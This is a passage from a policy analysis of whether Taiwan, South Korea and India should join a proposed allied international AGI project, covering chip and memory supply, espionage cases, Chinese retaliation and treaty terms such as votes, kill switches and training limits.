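The Asian Development Bank's history also suggests that Taiwan's membership need not keep China out. Taiwan was a founding member in 1966, under the name Republic of China. When China joined in 1986, the bank kept Taiwan as a member but renamed it "Taipei,China". Taiwan protested and stayed away from two annual meetings, then came back. China was much weaker then and wanted the bank's loans, so it might demand more today.

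Belfield avoids the problem by ruling out a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that frontier AI has far greater military and security uses than the physics on which rival states cooperate at CERN, and that the risk of espionage is very high. He still wants agreements with adversaries later, with the project serving as a place to monitor compliance. China could sign such an arms-control agreement without being a member alongside Taiwan, much as it negotiates with the United States now while the United States sells arms to Taiwan. If the aim is to slow the race, this seems a more likely way to involve China than selling it shares.

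### Would exclusion put the supply at risk?

Belfield's premise is that allies have resources the United States needs, "most importantly" TSMC. The United States does need TSMC, but that doesn't mean Taiwan must be a member. TSMC already sells most of its advanced chips to American companies without any treaty. DW puts semiconductors at about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, so it would be ruinous for Taiwan to cut off American customers. Doing so would also endanger the American arms sales and possible intervention that Taiwan's defence depends on.

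Taiwan has used chips to defend its status at least once. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended the restrictions two days later when South Africa agreed to talk. Taiwan risked little because South Africa is such a small customer, and it would be far more careful with the United States.

Slower, less visible resistance is more plausible. Taiwan could delay permits to send its newest chipmaking processes abroad, or TSMC could decline to build more capacity than it thought the market would need. MacAskill's plan is vulnerable to this. Forethought says Washington has reason to join partly because American companies would get priority at TSMC and the project could persuade TSMC to expand, but none of the nine founders can promise either.

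No version of the project includes a guarantee to defend Taiwan. Since 1979 American law has provided for arms sales to Taiwan but has not obliged the United States to fight for it, and a vote on AI deployments would not change that. Excluding Taiwan would harm its security mostly through the signal it sent. If Washington left Taiwan out explicitly to please Beijing, Chinese leaders might conclude that Washington would concede more.

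### Espionage

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the alleged theft of trade secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said that Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, asked former colleagues for confidential files to help his new employer sell etching machines for 2-nanometre production. TSMC had noticed unusual access to files and reported it. Prosecutors sought 14 years in prison for Chen and later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that it had ordered the theft.

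The secrets in that case allegedly went to a company from Japan, one of the founding countries in MacAskill's proposal. TSMC also sued a former senior executive, Lo Wei-jen, in November 2025 after he joined Intel, which denied using any TSMC secrets. An allied project would include companies like these, each with commercial reasons to learn the others' methods, so rules against leaks to China would not be enough.

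China has tried for longer and in more ways to get chip technology from Taiwan. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million in 2005 to settle claims that it had stolen trade secrets, and another $200 million plus shares in 2009. In 2020 UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, pleaded guilty in an American court to a trade-secret charge. Its employees had taken memory-chip designs from the American company Micron for a project with a Chinese state-backed firm. The security company CyCraft found that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for illegally recruiting engineers.

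China has also obtained restricted chips from TSMC without spying. In 2024 investigators found chips made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processors, although American rules forbade TSMC to supply Huawei. A Chinese design company had ordered them, probably more than two million, and TSMC stopped supplying that company. Any supply contract between the project and TSMC should therefore require TSMC to check who ends up with its chips, at least for large orders.

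Taiwan has tightened its laws on protecting technology. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act set prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing core technologies on behalf of China or other foreign powers, and the 2025 case was the first to use the new provisions. The government's list of core technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. People who work on listed technologies with government funding need permission to visit China. In June 2025 Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list.

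Spies in Taiwan's government and military may be a bigger worry for an AI project than spies in TSMC. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 64 people charged with spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022. Many were serving or retired soldiers. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Chinese intelligence can also recruit people who share its language and may have family or business in China. By the test for added leak risk, this is a strong reason not to give Taiwan weights or algorithmic secrets. It is hardly a reason to refuse Taiwan a dividend. TSMC can also make chips without seeing any of the project's secrets.

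### Four arrangements

If Taiwan joined as a founding member, the project would gain a firmer claim on TSMC's output and a fifth chip supplier among its founders. Taiwan would gain a say in major decisions and its greatest recognition in decades. It would also hold part of the key and have access to the kill switches. If China conquered the island, Taiwan's part of the key would be useless by itself, but Beijing could shut down the project's data centres if a single government could trigger a kill switch.

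China would probably react severely to Taiwan's membership. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in 2021 under the name "Taiwanese" rather than "Taipei", China downgraded relations and blocked Lithuanian exports. A treaty that made Taiwan a founder of a major AI project would be a much greater provocation. China could hold military exercises around the island or restrict exports of gallium, a metal used in specialised chips. It produces almost all of the world's gallium. The other founders would also have to sign a treaty with a government they do not recognise.

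MacAskill's draft treaty invites Taiwan to buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei". A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* cites the World Trade Organization and APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, as precedents, and suggests discounting the shares in exchange for chip plants. Taiwan would get the same rights as any other later member.

Taiwan belongs to both the WTO and APEC, but these precedents are less encouraging than they look, because China joined each one before Taiwan or at the same time. The members of the WTO's predecessor agreed in 1992 that Taiwan should not enter before China. China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined APEC together in 1991. APEC calls its members "economies",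 and Taiwan's president does not attend the leaders' meetings, so Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has gone instead several times.

If Taiwan joined the AI project while China stayed out, Beijing would therefore object even to the modest name. It would have fewer grounds to object than if Taiwan were a founding member, so some founders might find the compromise useful.

Taiwan could supply the project under contract. Belfield proposes that the project commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips. TSMC could reserve capacity in return, and the American and Taiwanese offices that act as unofficial embassies could sign a supporting agreement. The project would secure nearly everything it needs from Taiwan. Taiwan would earn money and could ask for more, such as early access to models for cyber defence. Beijing would protest, but it has tolerated decades of trade between TSMC and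 American companies.

TSMC could also become a shareholder. MacAskill's draft proposes inviting companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy non-voting equity, and TSMC is worth more than that. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, so it would share in the profits without signing an agreement.

The project could give Taiwan no formal role. It would buy processors from Nvidia and AMD, as AI companies do now, and leave them to deal with TSMC. This would give Beijing the least to object to. But the project would have to compete with every other customer in a shortage, and Taiwan would get no compensation for any extra danger the project created.

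A contract for Taiwan's chips is the best arrangement to begin with, because it requires neither diplomatic recognition nor a guess about what Beijing will do. MacAskill is therefore right to leave Taiwan off the list of founders, though the leak risk and the kill switches are better reasons than the hope that China will join.

The treaty should still guarantee Taiwan the right to join later, because the draft's voting rules would at first give the United States enough votes to refuse an applicant by itself. If Beijing offered to join on condition that Taiwan stayed out, a US president eager for a deal could accept without asking any other founder.

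## South Korea: memory chips and factories in China

TSMC's AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about four-fifths of it. South Korea is an American treaty ally that hosts 28,500 US troops, so admitting it would raise none of the diplomatic problems that admitting Taiwan would. The main worry is China, where both companies have large factories and where some of their former engineers have allegedly sold the companies' secrets.

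### What the memory does

Each time a model generates another word or part of a word, the processor must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose those weights take up 200 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes a fortieth of a second. With ordinary server memory, at perhaps 600 gigabytes a second, it would take a third of a second, and the processor would spend most of that time waiting for data.

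HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the kind of memory computers use while they are running. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each chip, fills them with copper, grinds the chip thinner than a hair and bonds eight, twelve or more chips on top of one another. One failed layer ruins the whole stack, so if each layer has a 1 percent chance of failing, about 11 percent of twelve-layer stacks will fail. Micron, the only large American producer, said in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM took about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

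The table's HBM figures come from the research firm Counterpoint, as given in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. The figures for all DRAM come from TrendForce, as given in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The HBM shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

| Company | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
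|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 18% | 20.6% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, which does not fit Counterpoint's figures. The ranking is uncertain, but the combined Korean share matters more to an allied project.

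DRAM is very scarce. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher, so the average price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). Micron expects the shortage to worsen through 2028 and has already committed most of its 2027 supply (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). NAND, the memory that stores data when the power is off, is a separate market, and its prices fell in November.

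### If Korean supply stopped

SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, so an export ban or a war there could remove about 82 percent of world supply. Each AI processor needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, so AI chip output would fall by about the same proportion once inventories ran out. Micron would then expand its HBM production. It could switch wafers from ordinary DRAM, but it would need more stacking equipment, and customers would have to test the new memory.

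The table is my rough estimate. I assume that processor makers hold two months of stock, and that Micron doubles its HBM output within the first year and again in the second.

| Time after the stoppage | Micron's output, as a share of former world supply | AI chip output lost |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 18% | Little, while stocks last |
| Third month | About 18% | 82% |
| One year | 36% | 64% |
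| Two years | 72% | 28% |

Over the two years, the world would lose about one year's production of AI chips. Nvidia could reduce the loss by putting less memory beside each processor, but the chips would perform somewhat worse.

An allied project would suffer much less if Washington gave it first claim on Micron's HBM. A one-gigawatt site with 450,000 GB300 processors needs about 130 million gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, which is a guess, that would cost $1.9 billion. If Micron still has 18 percent of the market, Bernstein's figures imply that it sells about $3.6 billion of HBM a quarter, enough to equip the site in seven weeks. But Micron makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, so it would be a poor substitute in a war that also closed Taiwan's ports.

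Using this leverage would seriously harm South Korea. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and Samsung and SK Hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. The United States could respond by withholding the American equipment and spare parts that their Korean factories need, or by doing less to protect South Korea against North Korea. Customers would also pay Micron to expand, and the Korean companies would permanently lose some of that business. An embargo is therefore very unlikely. Delays are more plausible, and could result from a slow export permit or a government order to supply Korean AI companies first.

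### Factories in China

Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). SK Hynix makes roughly 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi and perhaps a third of its NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. None of these plants makes HBM, but if SK Hynix lost Wuxi, it would have to decide how much of its Korean capacity to move from HBM to ordinary DRAM, which has become very profitable.

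China is also the largest market for Korean chips. In 2024, about a third of South Korea's chip exports went to mainland China and nearly a fifth to Hong Kong, which re-exports most of them. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, even when a Korean company makes it.

The plants depend on American equipment, and the US government has repeatedly changed the terms on which they can get it. It restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 but exempted the Korean plants, at first for a year and then indefinitely. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the exemption, calling it a loophole. The department said it would license equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them (BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025)). At the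 end of that year it gave Samsung and SK Hynix licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The licences cover one year at a time and limit quantities.

Both companies are upgrading their factories in China anyway. Samsung is moving its Xi'an factory from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, and says it is following American rules and adding no capacity. SK Hynix reportedly has approval to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian. It is unclear how these upgrades fit with the policy against them, or exactly which tools the US government has approved.

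SK Hynix also wanted to expand in Dalian and use the revenue to help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two NAND plants in New York for $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times in about two months, but the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, would not change his position, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, still without the licences, though one source also blamed the weak NAND market.

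The rules may soon get stricter. Members of Congress are trying to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment (葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). It would burden the Korean plants in China but also slow their Chinese competitors (고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*). Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools that cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). If they bought these tools, Chinese toolmakers would gain two of the world's most demanding customers, contrary to Washington's aims.

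### How China applied pressure over THAAD

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, to protect itself from North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. After the Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course for the site, Chinese authorities closed most of Lotte's roughly 110 supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visits fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017. Hyundai Research Institute, a Korean think tank, forecast a loss of 8.5 trillion won, or about 0.5 percent of South Korea's GDP.

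China did not restrict trade in chips during the THAAD dispute. South Korea's total exports to China rose by 14 percent in 2017, largely because Chinese manufacturers needed its memory chips. South Korea kept its original THAAD battery, but the dispute eased that October when it said it would accept no more batteries, would not join a wider American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance.

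China therefore failed to reverse the decision but got assurances about later ones. If South Korea joined an allied project, China could press Seoul for similar assurances, such as a promise to host none of the project's data centres. China might not spare memory chips from retaliation next time. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The Chinese company YMTC now has 38.5 percent of China's NAND market and Samsung has 33.5 percent. China could therefore do without Korean NAND more easily than before, though it still has no good substitute for Korean HBM.

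### Stolen memory technology

South Korean prosecutors have brought a series of cases over memory chip technology that went to Chinese companies. Police or prosecutors estimated the losses in these cases, and they have some reason to choose high figures.

| Case | What went to China | Result | Estimated loss or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Samsung manager who joined CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker | Manufacturing process for 18-nanometre DRAM | Seven years in prison at first trial, February 2025 | See next row |
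| Ten people linked to CXMT, several formerly at Samsung | A newer DRAM process, allegedly including hundreds of steps that one engineer copied by hand | Charged in December 2025 | 5 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of Samsung's sales in 2024 alone |
| Choi Jinseog, a former Samsung and SK Hynix executive who founded a chip company in Chengdu | Samsung's 20-nanometre DRAM process | Charged in 2024 | 4.3 trillion won |
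| SK Hynix employee who joined Huawei | Thousands of printed pages on reducing chip defects | 18 months in prison, raised to five years on appeal | None published |
| Employee at SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary | About 11,000 photographs, some allegedly on bonding methods for HBM | Charged in May 2025 | None published |

The engineer with the notebook is the most worrying example for an AI project, because Samsung could block memory sticks and email but couldn't stop someone from copying information by hand. An AI project's essential algorithmic secrets would fit in far fewer pages than a memory process with hundreds of steps.

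These were company secrets, and the South Korean government might guard its own better, though its record is also mixed. In 2024 South Korean investigators found that a civilian employee of the military's intelligence command had sold the identities of undercover agents to a suspected Chinese intelligence officer. A military court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. North Korean hackers are a second threat. Around the start of 2024, they stole designs from at least two South Korean makers of chip equipment.

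The cases also show that South Korea detects and punishes leaks. A country with no prosecutions might not be looking for leaks. I still assume the leak risk is higher in South Korea than in Britain or Australia, mainly because Chinese companies have spent years recruiting South Korean engineers.

### South Korea's plans and its position

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025 after the martial law crisis, wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His government is paying several companies to develop Korean models. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver.

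If those processors all matched the GB300 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 45 days. Under MacAskill's treaty, South Korea would need permission for any larger run. The government's own 50,000 processors would take almost eight months to reach that level, so the limit would matter little unless the government pooled the country's chips.

President Lee has tried to improve relations with China without loosening the American alliance. In Washington in August 2025 he said South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security and China for trade, as it once had, and in January 2026 he made a state visit to Beijing. South Korea signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the stricter San Francisco text on their first day. Beijing is trying to take advantage of the licence dispute. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*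 (James Jungbok Lee, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. It also suggests that Washington may not have taken enough account of the companies' commercial interests.

### Purchase contracts or membership

Memory makers already sell much of the world's supply under long-term contracts. SK Hynix has them with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, and TrendForce says such contracts cap prices on about half of all DRAM purchases. An allied project could also sign one, pay part of the price in advance and build up a reserve. At the same guessed price, enough HBM for five gigawatts of data centres would cost about $10 billion, or 1 percent of MacAskill's trillion. The reserve would also help if a war with North Korea shut down the factories, since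 no treaty could keep them running.

A contract with SK Hynix does not bind the South Korean government, which could still hold up exports. Membership would make that less likely, but not by enough to justify full access to weights and secrets. Suppose a stoppage would delay the project by four months, and South Korea with full access had a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious leak. Adding it to eight members with a 2 percent chance each would raise the combined risk by about 4 percentage points. If a leak erased a twelve-month lead, the added risk would reduce the expected lead by about half a month per year. To offset this, membership would have to reduce the yearly chance of a stoppage by 13 percentage points, but that chance is probably much lower than 13 percent even without membership.

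Giving South Korea a vote and a dividend would reveal few secrets. Washington already asks the country to accept lost sales and restricted factories in China, and joining an allied project would add to those demands. A vote would give Seoul a say in them and a benefit to show its public if China retaliated again. MacAskill is therefore right to make South Korea a founder. But the treaty should require several governments to agree before anyone can use a kill switch, and it should not give Korean staff access to algorithmic secrets by default. The project's data centres should go elsewhere, because much of the Seoul region is within range of North Korean artillery.

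The project should sign the memory contracts before it negotiates membership. Most of the supply for 2027 is already committed, and the South Korean government might decide that a vote in the project is not worth another dispute with China like the one over THAAD.

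## India: a nonaligned power as a prospective member

India has far more people and engineers than any other candidate, but it makes none of the advanced chips an allied project needs. Unlike South Korea, it has no defence treaty with the United States. Its governments have avoided binding alliances since independence in 1947, a policy they used to call nonalignment and now call strategic autonomy.

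### Strategic autonomy in practice

The Council on Foreign Relations' *India After the Liberal Order* (2026) traces India's nonalignment to the struggle against British rule, which left the country's leaders unwilling to take orders from the West again. Nonalignment never required India to treat the great powers equally. In 1971, four months before a war with Pakistan, India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that promised consultations if either country was attacked. Hasnain's *India and the Changing Geometry of Great-Power Relations* describes the modern version as building relations with competing camps without formally joining any.

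Russia supplied 36 percent of India's arms imports in 2020–24, down from 72 percent in 2010–14, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. India still flies Russian-designed fighters and will need parts for them for many years. It also operates Russia's S-400 air-defence system. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying the S-400 and sanctioned Turkey's arms-buying agency in 2020, but it has never sanctioned India for buying the system.

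India bought little Russian oil before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2024 Russia supplied more than a third of India's crude imports, at a discount.

India belongs to BRICS, a group of 11 countries that includes China and Russia, and to the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia. The Quad is not an alliance. After its leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, they announced a joint exercise for maritime patrol aircraft and closer work on cyber security, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), but they did not promise to defend one another.

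### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In August 2025 President Trump raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. An interim trade deal in February 2026 reduced the tariff to 18 percent. Congress then passed the Graham Act, which became law in September and provides for tariffs of up to 100 percent on the five largest buyers of Russian oil or gas, including India and China (Kulkarni, *Trump waives tariffs on Russian oil buyers*, 2026). Trump put the tariffs into effect on 16 October and waived them in the same order (Prokerala, *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India*, 2026).

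Indian refiners had started buying less Russian oil while the bill was still in Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Deferred 100% US tariffs offer only temporary relief to India* (2026). American pressure can therefore change what India does. But Trump can end the waiver at any time, and Singh (2026), in *Russian Oil Or US Markets*, expects India to struggle to replace Russian oil quickly. An Indian official could reasonably conclude that the country should depend less on Washington.

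India's relations with China have improved since 2020, when a fight between soldiers in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed border, killed 20 Indians and at least four Chinese. President Xi Jinping came to New Delhi for the BRICS summit in September 2026, his first visit to India since 2019. He and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to work towards settling the border (The Straits Times, *Modi and Xi express commitment to resolving border issue*, 2026). They also discussed market access and supply chains (Raj, *Xi’s India return signals thaw in ties*, 2026). Business Standard's *Managing expectations* (2026) judged that the summit let the two countries mend ties but not reset them.

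Within ten weeks of hosting Xi, India had signed the San Francisco Declaration and Modi had met the other Quad leaders. Xi also went to Washington in September for his second meeting with Trump in six months, Hasnain notes, so India could not be sure how long the United States would want a partner against China.

### Exceptions for India

The 2008 civil nuclear agreement is the clearest case of the United States changing its rules for India. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a weapon before 1967. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

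In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, largely because he wanted a strong partner in Asia as China rose. Under the deal, India would put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. It could keep its weapons and use the other eight reactors as it liked. The deal took three years to complete. Congress had to change American law, the Indian government had to survive a confidence vote over the deal, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to grant an exemption.

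The agreement gave India access to fuel and reactors but not membership in the suppliers' group. India applied to join in 2016, and China has blocked its application. The commercial results also disappointed Washington. A 2010 Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident, and no American company had started building a reactor under the agreement by the time India changed the law in December 2025.

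Later exceptions were smaller. In 2018 the Commerce Department put India in the same group as NATO allies for many licence-free exports. In January 2023 the American and Indian national security advisers launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, which covered AI, chips, quantum computing, space and defence. The initiative was not based on a treaty, and the Trump administration replaced it with a similar programme, TRUST, in February 2025. Despite this cooperation, the Biden administration placed India in the middle tier of its chip rule in January 2025, and India was absent when Pax Silica began that December.

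India signed the Pax Silica declaration ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. Its chip industry had hardly changed in that time, so the explanation is mostly political:

- In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would receive an invitation, according to Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*.
- Early in February India's foreign minister attended an American meeting on critical minerals, as New Kerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency* mentions, and the two governments agreed on the interim trade deal.
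- The summit gave both of them a good occasion to sign. Bhandari points out that the declaration mentions AI seven times and semiconductors only once.

Israel and Singapore signed Pax Silica at its launch, and neither has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* is wrong to call India the first member that is not a US treaty ally. India still had more to explain at home than either of them. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the San Francisco text of November does not name China, which probably helped.

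### What India has and what it promises

| | In place | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About a fifth of the world's chip design engineers, by the government's estimate | More processors designed by Indian companies |
| Chipmaking | Assembly and testing, including a Micron plant that opened in early 2026 | A Tata factory for 28-nanometre and older chips |
| Government-backed compute | About 38,000 AI processors of various kinds | 20,000 more |
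| Data centres | About 1.5 GW of all kinds in 2025 | A $15 billion Google site, and $110 billion from the Indian conglomerate Reliance over seven years |
| AI models | Several trained from scratch, the largest with about 105 billion weights | Models that compete with the best |

India's engineers are its most valuable contribution. Most of its chip designers work for foreign companies such as Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, which already benefit from their work without a treaty. Most of India's best AI researchers work abroad.

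The factories would not help an AI project for many years. TSMC began making 28-nanometre chips in 2011, and today's AI processors need a process several generations newer. When India signed Pax Silica, the State Department also praised its capacity to refine critical minerals, but India's World says that India refines less than 2 percent of the critical minerals it uses. Indian companies do make data-centre equipment that the project could buy. Bhandari ranks some of them among the world's ten largest suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear.

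Bhandari considers compute India's main bottleneck. India's 38,000 processors come from American companies, and they are spread across several providers and buildings. Even if they all matched Nvidia's H100 and worked together, they would need about 76 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The 35,000 newer chips that the US government cleared for the Emirati company G42 could do the same run in less than half that time.

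The promised data centres would be much larger, but smaller than their descriptions suggest. Google describes its site in Visakhapatnam as gigawatt-scale, but at Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, its $15 billion would pay for about 0.3 gigawatts, including the chips. Google would also own the computers, so India would only host them.

Data from India's enormous population, in its 22 official languages, would help a model serve Indians better but would probably do little to speed up AI research. The Indian market is also large, but much less lucrative than its size suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week. Most of them presumably paid nothing. In any case, the project could license the data and sell in India without admitting the country as a member.

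India's political standing would be harder for the project to secure. India speaks for developing countries more credibly than any of the founding members MacAskill proposes could, and its AI summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. However, much of that credibility comes from India's distance from the United States. If other governments thought India had joined an American bloc in exchange for technology, its support would persuade fewer of them.

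### Reliability in a crisis with China

One argument against admitting India is that it might not side with the other members if China blockaded Taiwan. The project might have to decide within days whether to deploy a model for cyber defence or move work out of Asia. Each member would need to know that the others would keep its secrets, keep supplies moving and not trade their votes for concessions from China. India has promised none of this and is unlikely to. Ashley Tellis, who helped negotiate the nuclear agreement, argued in *America's Bad Bet on India* (2023) that India would never join an American confrontation with China unless China directly threatened it.

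China could also give India reasons to stay neutral, by offering it a better deal on the border or by moving more troops there. India's World reports that interruptions in the supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets have already hurt India's car and electronics industries.

India's conflict with China partly answers concerns about its nonalignment. When China invaded in 1962, Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister most closely associated with nonalignment, asked President Kennedy for American fighter squadrons. After the Galwan fight, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and in 2021 it left Huawei out of its 5G trials. According to American news reports, the United States gave India intelligence about Chinese positions before another border clash in December 2022. India has presumably also stayed out of China's AI organisation, since Kazakhstan was the only country known in August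 2026 to belong to both that group and Pax Silica.

But in all of these cases India was defending itself. Bhandari expects that if India ever barred Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei, and not at Washington's request. Based on this record, the project has good reason to expect Indian cooperation in a Himalayan crisis, but hardly any reason to expect it in a crisis over Taiwan.

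How much damage India could do as a neutral member matters more than whether it signs a treaty, because alliance treaties are an imperfect guide to how countries behave. Turkey was a NATO ally when it bought the S-400 from Russia. Sweden stayed out of NATO until 2024, yet it had secretly shared signals intelligence with the United States and Britain since the 1950s. The project could replace anything India supplies, so India's neutrality would do little harm if it held only a small vote. As a tenth founder it could do more harm, because India and any three other founders could block a major decision. It would also hold part of the key to the weights and have access to the kill switches.

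### India's record with shared technology

The 1974 test is a bad precedent, because India used foreign technology for a purpose that Canada, its supplier, had not agreed to. Indian officials called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but this did not satisfy Canada. Supporters of the 2008 agreement fairly answered that India had not spread nuclear weapons technology to other countries. Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, by contrast, had sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

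In a more recent case, Bloomberg reported in October 2024, based on trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. At eight AI processors each, that would be nearly 9,000 chips. The US government sanctioned the company and 18 others in India later that month. The exporter was a private company reselling goods. India's government said the companies had not broken Indian law, which is not very reassuring because it means Indian law did not stop the trade.

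India's secrets have leaked as well. In 2023 police arrested the director of a defence research laboratory for allegedly giving missile information to a Pakistani agent he had met online. India also makes the BrahMos cruise missile in a joint venture with Russia, so Russian engineers have legitimate reasons to work closely with Indian ones. Although India has bought American aircraft and drones for years, there is no public evidence that it has passed American military secrets to Moscow.

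Some founders may have their own grievances against India. In 2023 Canada accused Indian agents of involvement in the murder of a Sikh activist near Vancouver, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged an Indian intelligence officer over a plot to kill another in New York. India denies ordering either. V-Dem also classes India as an electoral autocracy, which counts against giving its government powerful surveillance tools.

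Nobody can calculate a precise leak risk from this record. If India were as likely to leak as the careless member in the earlier calculation, giving it full access would add about 8 percentage points to the combined yearly risk, far more than India's contribution would justify.

### Would India accept a limit on training?

Under MacAskill's treaty, India would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 operations. This would hardly constrain India today. Its government-backed processors would take about two years to reach the limit, even if they were all used for a single run. Training India's largest home-grown model probably took less than a hundredth of the limit.

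India would probably object on principle to a treaty that let a few governments build superintelligence while others had to ask for permission. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty on very similar grounds, because that treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to build any. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who became foreign minister that December, called this "nuclear apartheid". India did sign an American-led AI statement in June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026)), but that would not make it easier to persuade, since the statement, in MLex's summary, favors growth over strict regulation.

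India has also lost access to foreign technology before. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it the Cray supercomputer it wanted, and India built its own. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, and restored them after Nayara went to court. After a case like this, an Indian government will worry about running hospitals or the army on a model that foreigners can switch off.

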